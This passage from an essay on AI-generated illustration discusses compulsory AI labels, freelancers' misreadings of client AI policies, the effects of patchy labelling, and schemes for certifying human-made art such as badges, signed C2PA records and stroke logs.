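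The dispute that led to the illustrator Shuixing's livestreamed drawing trial began with a similar mark on Xiaohongshu. A platform that has to publicly mark pictures it suspects are AI-made should also have to explain its suspicion and let the artist appeal. Otherwise, the artist may have to answer the accusation in public.

### The arguments over compulsory labels

Supporters of labels say that viewers have a right to know what they are looking at. The argument is strongest when someone pays for a picture because a person drew it. Clients who care how a picture was made can't reliably tell by looking at it, and the others can ignore the label. Chen and colleagues add that people tend to credit unlabelled works they like to human artists. Accurate labels would therefore most surprise people who already like an AI picture. It is not known whether this would change what they share or buy.

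Labels may also protect human artists from sellers who pass off generated work as their own, but they do much less to protect artists from competition by openly labelled AI images. On the stock image marketplace that Goldberg and Lam studied, sales of images made without AI fell even though customers could see the labels.

Critics worry that labels create stigma. In experiments, an AI label makes people like the same picture slightly less and can make them think much less of its maker. Some of this happens because the label tells clients something they want to know. If a client would not have paid for a generated portrait, losing the sale does not justify hiding how the artist made it. The stigma becomes unfair when the label leads viewers to believe that AI did more than it did.

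Labelling poses a serious problem for AI-assisted work because an illustrator who draws a knight by hand and generates the clouds behind it could receive the same "AI" label as someone who typed "knight" into a generator. The March draft of the European code dropped an earlier classification that separated AI-generated from AI-assisted content. However, the final code offers separate icons reading "AI generated" and "AI modified", and encourages signatories to say what the AI changed. User tests found that icons with a written explanation were clearer.

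Even two icons don't cover some common ways of working. If an artist generates a composition and then paints every part of it by hand, AI has not modified the painting, but "AI generated" would also be misleading. A client would learn much more from a short note such as "composition generated, painted by hand". But platforms cannot easily sort or filter thousands of such notes, which is partly why yes-or-no tags are popular.

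The hardest objection to answer is that these rules mainly bind honest people. Someone who plans to pass off generated work as their own can leave off a tag as easily as lie to a client. If the truth comes out, a rule does let the site delete the picture and the buyer point to a broken promise. But like Tor's no-AI clause, it deters people only if they are likely to be caught.

### Freelancers who misread AI policies

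Even people who want to follow a rule may misunderstand it. For *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), Hwang, Wong and colleagues interviewed 41 freelancers, then surveyed 100 freelancers and 145 clients. They also showed clients' AI policies to another 100 freelancers and asked what the policies allowed. The participants did many kinds of freelance work, so the results are not specific to illustrators.

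Freelancers were most often passive about disclosing their use of AI. Of the 41 interviewed, 16 told clients only if asked, and just five preferred to volunteer everything up front. Many thought of AI as ordinary software, and fear was usually not the reason for staying quiet. One said that announcing it would be like discussing with a boss which program to use for email.

About 26% of clients wanted freelancers to disclose AI use without being asked, but only 9% of freelancers said they would. Part of the reason was that nearly two-thirds of freelancers mistakenly thought clients could usually recognise AI use from the finished work, so they took a client's silence as permission. Clients were much less sure, rating their confidence only slightly above the middle of a five-point scale.

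Written policies removed only some of the guesswork. Freelancers said they would follow a policy if they had one, but they often read it differently from the client who wrote it. They tended to overestimate how much AI use a restrictive policy allowed and underestimate how much a policy encouraging AI allowed.

The biggest problems came from policies that allowed AI for "minor" or "major" tasks. Clients considered coming up with ideas a major task, while many freelancers considered early brainstorming minor. The same disagreement could easily arise over an illustration if the artist generates ten rough compositions before drawing one. The artist may see this as preparation, but the client may have paid for the idea as much as for the drawing.

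Clients meant different things by "no AI". Some banned it entirely, while others still allowed it for administration or drafts. Clients who prohibited AI expected freelancers to disclose any use, but freelancers often reasoned that disclosure would only confirm their misconduct. A strict ban may therefore lead to less disclosure than a permissive rule, even though clients who ban AI probably care most about disclosure.

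Hwang and colleagues also found that freelancers who had worked under explicit policies before were better at interpreting new ones. An art site could give its members similar practice by publishing worked examples. It could say whether they may generate a pose reference, trace a generated picture, fill in a background with AI or enlarge a finished piece with it, instead of telling them to use AI "with common sense". The list would need regular updates, but artists could check it before starting work.

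About 81% of the clients in the study encouraged freelancers to use AI in some capacity, and none of the freelancers described a direct conflict with a client over it. One freelancer said it was "better to ask for forgiveness than permission" because the benefits far outweighed the risks. An illustrator in a community that condemns AI could not count on forgiveness, so they might weigh the benefits and risks very differently.

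### Unlabelled pictures when labelling is patchy

Once some AI pictures carry labels, viewers may assume that the rest are human work. Suppose, as an invented example, that a site has 1,000 pictures, of which 200 are AI-generated. After the site introduces a label, the makers of 120 AI pictures use it and the makers of the other 80 do not. The share of AI pictures among those without a label is then

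80 ÷ (80 + 800) ≈ 9%,

down from 20% before. An unlabelled picture has become better evidence of human work, though it is still far from proof.

In the earlier lemons example, clients who understood this would raise their offer for an unlabelled picture from 84 to about 93. Artists who didn't use AI would gain, but so would the makers of the 80 hidden AI pictures, while people who labelled their AI pictures would get only 20 for each. If clients assumed that every unlabelled picture was human-made, they would offer 100, which would increase the reward for cheating further.

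Patchy labelling also makes accusations less reliable. Before labelling, a viewer as skilled as the professional artists tested by Ha and colleagues would correctly flag 150 AI pictures and wrongly flag 192 human ones, so 44% of accusations would be correct. Among the unlabelled pictures, the same viewer would correctly flag 60 and still wrongly flag 192, so only 24% would be correct. Accuracy falls because people who openly use AI are no longer under suspicion, while honest artists still are. An accusation would also be more serious, because it would imply that the artist had broken the labelling rule.

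Research on news supports the concern that people trust unlabelled content too much. When only some news items carry a warning, people find the others more credible, even after researchers explain how the warnings work. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes this earlier finding, known as the implied truth effect.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested AI labels on images. They showed 24 made-up social media posts, based largely on real ones, to 1,354 people from the United States and the EU. Half the posts had AI-generated images and half had human-made ones, and half of each kind made true claims. One group saw no labels, a second saw a label on every AI image, and a third saw some images labelled incorrectly.

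Participants were slightly better at rejecting false claims that came with AI images when the images were labelled, correctly judging these posts false 84.9% of the time, compared with 82.1% without labels. But people in the groups that saw labels were also more likely to believe false claims that came with human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims that came with AI images. They seem to have used the label as a shortcut for deciding whether a post was true, although it only described how the image was made.

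Participants in these experiments judged news and were not asked who had made a picture. The mistake would be more natural with art, because the label is about who made the picture. Researchers could test this by showing one group an online gallery in which half of the AI pictures are labelled, then asking who made the unlabelled pictures. A second group would see the same gallery without labels.

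Labels could also have the opposite effect, by reminding viewers that AI pictures exist. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes an experiment in which people read identical Airbnb profiles, all written by humans, but some were told that AI had written them. This lowered their trust only if they thought they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. Horton and colleagues likewise found that people rated images as less skilful after being told that some were AI-made, but not which ones.

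Which effect is stronger probably depends on how many AI pictures viewers think are labelled. If they believe nearly all of them are, artists whose work has no label benefit. If they have just read about a generated book cover that nobody labelled, a missing label may not make them trust an artist any more than before. In focus groups run by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, some participants said they would lose trust in labels even if mistakes were rare.

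## Ways of certifying that a person made a picture

Labelling rules rely on people who use AI to admit it, so a cheat only has to keep quiet. Some artists and companies have tried marking human work instead, so that a cheat has to make a false promise or fake evidence. The mark may be a badge, which passes on the artist's promise; a signed record inside the picture file, which identifies the program or camera that produced the file; or a recording of the artist at work, which shows how the lines appeared. None of these can rule out that the artist copied the design from an AI picture.

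### Badges and declarations

BBC News found at least eight initiatives offering labels such as "Proudly Human", according to PetaPixel's *The Race to Find a Universal ‘No AI’ Logo is On* (2026). The simplest badges are icons that anyone can download. The designer HINOKODO, in *Human Made*, lets people name their own price for a set of icons and asks them to use them "in good faith". In Publishers Weekly's *The Irreplaceable Value of Human-Made Art*, an illustrator describes offering a "created with human intelligence" badge in return for a promise. Another downloadable mark, which appeared in April 2025, has had more than 249,000 views on Instagram, according to 100 Archive's *Hi from a Human*, though that figure doesn't show how many artists use it.

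Other schemes rely on membership. DesCan's *Human Designed™* mark lets members of a Canadian designers' association declare that a project involved no generative AI. VerifiedHuman, founded in 2023, compares itself to Fair Trade coffee. Creators commit to standards for their own field, and a five-level scale defines when AI stops being a tool and becomes the creator. Joining is free, with optional payments, and VerifiedHuman does not scan anyone's work. It reports creators in more than 25 countries, but that figure doesn't show how many people have joined.

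ArtHelper's *Human-Made Art™* mark involves more checking. An AI detector examines the work an artist submits, staff review whatever it flags, and trusted community members vote on unclear cases. ArtHelper's *Verification Guide* lists the price as $5 a month or $59.88 a year. It advertises a $36 saving for paying yearly, but the actual saving is 12 cents. The company aims to have a million artists by the end of 2026. ArtHelper's *Certificate of Humanity* shows certificate number 610, dated 15 April 2026. If ArtHelper numbers its certificates in order, it had verified about 600 artists by then.

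Staff review only what the detector flags, so an AI picture that it misses can pass. The mark also certifies the artist rather than each picture, so an artist could qualify with hand-drawn work, put the badge on a personal website and later add generated pictures there that ArtHelper has never examined.

In Spence's terms, a badge is a weak signal because a cheat can get one as easily as an honest artist. A $5 fee doesn't change that, since both pay it. A badge can still help a client who later discovers that the artist used AI, because the client can point to a specific broken promise. But like a "no AI" line on a profile, it is unlikely to reassure someone who already doubts the artist.

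The schemes also define "human-made" differently. The consumer researcher Amna Khan told BBC News that competing definitions confuse buyers. Sasha Luccioni, who has written about the backlash against AI, told the BBC that AI is now part of so many tools that "AI-free" is hard to define, and that certificates should recognise degrees of AI use. Some marks cover less than a buyer might assume. The Authors Guild's *Human Authored Certification* applies to the text of a book, so a novel with that mark could have an AI-generated cover.

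### Signed records in the file

Content Credentials are records that cameras and programs attach to a file. They follow the C2PA standard, which several social media platforms have adopted.

The first way is for the camera or drawing program to sign the file. It writes statements about the file, such as which tool made it, and uses the picture's data to calculate a short code that would change if someone altered the data. It then signs the code and the statements with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and a certificate links that key to its owner. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Leica sold the first consumer camera with this feature in October 2023, and that Adobe has built it into its creative programs.

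As the artist edits the picture, a program that supports the standard can add further signed statements and list other pictures used in it. These "ingredients" may have signed records of their own, as *Content ARCs* (2025) explains. If an illustrator imports a generated sky, the record of the finished picture could therefore lead back to the generator.

Finally, a website has to keep the record, check it and show it to viewers. Screenshots and most ways of uploading a picture remove the record, so a missing one is no evidence against an artist. Artists can preserve the record by sending the client the original file.

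Even an intact record with a valid signature proves less than many clients would expect. According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), the standard's only security promises are that software checking a file should detect tampering with the record and changes to the protected parts of the file. Neither promise covers what the artist was looking at while drawing.

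Adam Horshack showed how to make a Nikon Z6 III sign an AI-generated image, and in November 2025 Nikon revoked the camera's certificate. When Golaszewski and colleagues tested the image months later, Adobe's checking tool still accepted the signature and another tool rejected it. Neither showed the user that Nikon had revoked the certificate. The team also replaced the time of signing without the tools detecting the change, which matters to an artist who wants to prove that a picture existed before a certain date. They advise against relying on the system for journalism or legal evidence until its designers fix these faults.

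Signed records are better at exposing careless cheats than careful ones. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) reports that OpenAI attaches these records and a hidden watermark to its generated pictures, and that Google's image tools add the same kind of watermark. Someone who sells an unaltered picture from one of these generators may leave this evidence in the file, but redrawing the picture by hand removes both the record and the watermark.

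### Records of the drawing process

Layered files, time-lapses and logs of each pen stroke record more of an artist's labour than the finished picture does. Shen and colleagues note that artists on TikTok and Reddit have answered accusations with time-lapses of themselves drawing, sometimes recreating an existing work. A recreation shows that the artist can draw the picture now, but it doesn't prove that they made the original, because they have the finished version to copy from.

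Software can also invent a drawing process for a finished picture. *The Drawing You Watch Is the Portrait You Keep* (2026) describes a portrait system that takes a finished image, works out an order of strokes from fixed rules and replays them for the sitter. The system's creator tells sitters what is happening. A cheat could do the same without telling anyone, so a replay is convincing only if something shows that the drawing program recorded the strokes live.

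Researchers have worked on this problem for text. Condrey (2026), in *Witnessd*, presents a program that adds a tiny delay, between 0.5 and 3 thousandths of a second, to each keystroke. The program calculates each delay from a secret code, the current state of the document, the typing rhythm and the previous delay. Someone who wants to forge the record without the secret code has to guess every delay, and each has about 2,500 possible values. For 50 keystrokes, the chance of guessing them all is

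(1 ÷ 2,500)⁵⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹⁷⁰.

In tests, the program accepted all 1,000 genuine records and rejected all 30,000 forgeries. Someone with deep enough control of the computer could still defeat it. But Condrey argues that an accuser would then have to claim that someone had taken over a particular computer at a particular time, not just that the record might be fake. Illustrators would benefit from a similar requirement, since people often accuse them in vague terms.

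A drawing program could probably protect pen strokes in a similar way, but Condrey tested only typing. The method proves that someone typed a text, but they could have been copying it from a chatbot, and the same limit would apply to drawing. It also can't produce a record for work that is already finished.

Even a complete and accurate log may not show how much of a picture is the artist's own. In Sahni, Dierk and colleagues' *Who Shaped What?* (2026), 20 people edited images with AI, marked what they and the AI had contributed, and then looked at a record of their session. Seeing the record reminded them of steps they had forgotten, but it did not always change whom they credited. Someone who corrected the AI until the picture matched their own idea could leave a similar record to someone who developed an idea the AI had suggested.

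*IDraw* (2026) compares a disputed drawing with drawings the artist registered before the dispute. This could help an artist who has no recording, but the system was designed to catch people who put the wrong name on a drawing, not to establish whether the artist used AI.

### A traced picture

Suppose an illustrator accepts a commission for a knight in a snowy forest, generates the picture with an AI tool and traces it by hand. The drawing program records every stroke and signs the finished file, but the result is still AI-assisted work.

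Whether the illustrator could honestly use a badge depends on the scheme. DesCan requires work made entirely without generative AI, so the drawing would not qualify. It would also fail the standard in Lera Auerbach's *Made by Humans*, which excludes work whose content originated with AI. HINOKODO forbids using its icons on products that used AI-generated creative content, which probably rules out the drawing too. ArtHelper forbids pictures made mainly by prompting but welcomes tools that support the artist's eye and hand, so its reviewers could decide either way.

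What the other records contain depends on where the illustrator put the generated picture.

| Evidence | Generated picture imported into the drawing file | Generated picture on a second screen |
|---|---|---|
| Badge | The illustrator's promise | The illustrator's promise |
| Signed record | A valid signature, and possibly the generated picture as an ingredient | A valid signature and no sign of AI |
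| Stroke log | Every stroke, and the import if the program logs it | Every stroke and no sign of AI |

If an artist copied a generated image from a second screen, the signed record and the stroke log would both be accurate, but a client could still be misled about who designed the picture. The log might show few corrections, but so would the log of an honest artist who traced a paper sketch, and a cheat could add some false starts.

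A client paying for an original composition would learn more by discussing several rough ideas with the illustrator before the final drawing begins, although a generator could have produced those ideas too.

### The costs of proof

Saving a layered file takes little effort. Recording the making of every picture takes storage and attention, and streaming it is harder still. Shen and colleagues cite researchers who argue that streaming slow creative work can lose viewers' interest and leave artists feeling vulnerable, which makes many reluctant to stream all of it. A private recording has no audience, but it can capture messages from other clients or designs that a publisher has not yet announced. If the artist cuts these out, the gaps may look suspicious.

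Artists who work on paper have no stroke log. They can photograph the finished drawing with a camera that signs its pictures, but the signature would be just as valid on a photograph of a printed AI image. A video of the artist drawing, filmed from above, would be better evidence. People who draw in short sessions over several weeks do better with a log than with a livestreamed trial, because a log can include long breaks. The log may still have gaps if they switch between programs or devices.

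Access to these tools also varies between countries. Alliance Lab's *Labelling Human Work in the Face of the AI Flow* (2026) summarises an article in which Slobodan Kovrlija raises the concern that creators in the Global South may have to meet standards set elsewhere while having less access to the means of verification. An illustrator there who sells to clients abroad could lose orders because they don't have a particular program or camera.

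Artists who rely on signed records also depend on the companies that issue and check certificates. One image from an Arizona government pilot passed the checks in January 2025 and failed them a year later, although nobody had changed the file. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. An illustrator accused of using AI to make a three-year-old picture might find that its signed record no longer passes the checks. Some artists may also resent depending on Adobe, which helped develop Content Credentials and also sells generative AI tools.

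### Whether artists should be free to refuse

Taylor and colleagues oppose compulsory verification, arguing that it would shift power from artists to technology developers and that some communities may experience it as surveillance. The blogger Case Duckworth makes a related objection to website badges, quoted in Manual do Usuário's *I don’t really like the “Human-made” badging trend*. Duckworth sees third-party verification as another way to turn everything into a commodity, and thinks people who don't use AI should "just say so".

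The objection is strongest for people who post drawings for free, because a rule that made them record themselves would take away their privacy to reassure strangers who have bought nothing from them.

Clients who are paying for human labour have a particular reason to ask for evidence of it, and some publishers now do. The request is much like asking a builder for photographs of the pipes before the wall covers them. An artist can refuse, but the client can then hire someone else.

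That freedom means little if every client demands a recording, because an artist who values privacy would then have to choose between being recorded and earning a living. A platform that required recordings from all its artists would force that choice even on those whose clients would take their word.

Some critics want more certainty than a badge, signature or log can provide. Degen (2026) writes in *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans* that when the Writers' Union of Canada launched a certificate for books in November 2026, one of the first questions was how it would verify that authors used the label honestly. Illustrators will face the same question.

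Clients can decide how much evidence to ask for based on the commission. A few dated sketches may be enough for a small avatar, while a publisher with a no-AI clause in its contract has more reason to ask for a layered file. The client should say before work starts what evidence they want, who will see it and when they will delete it.
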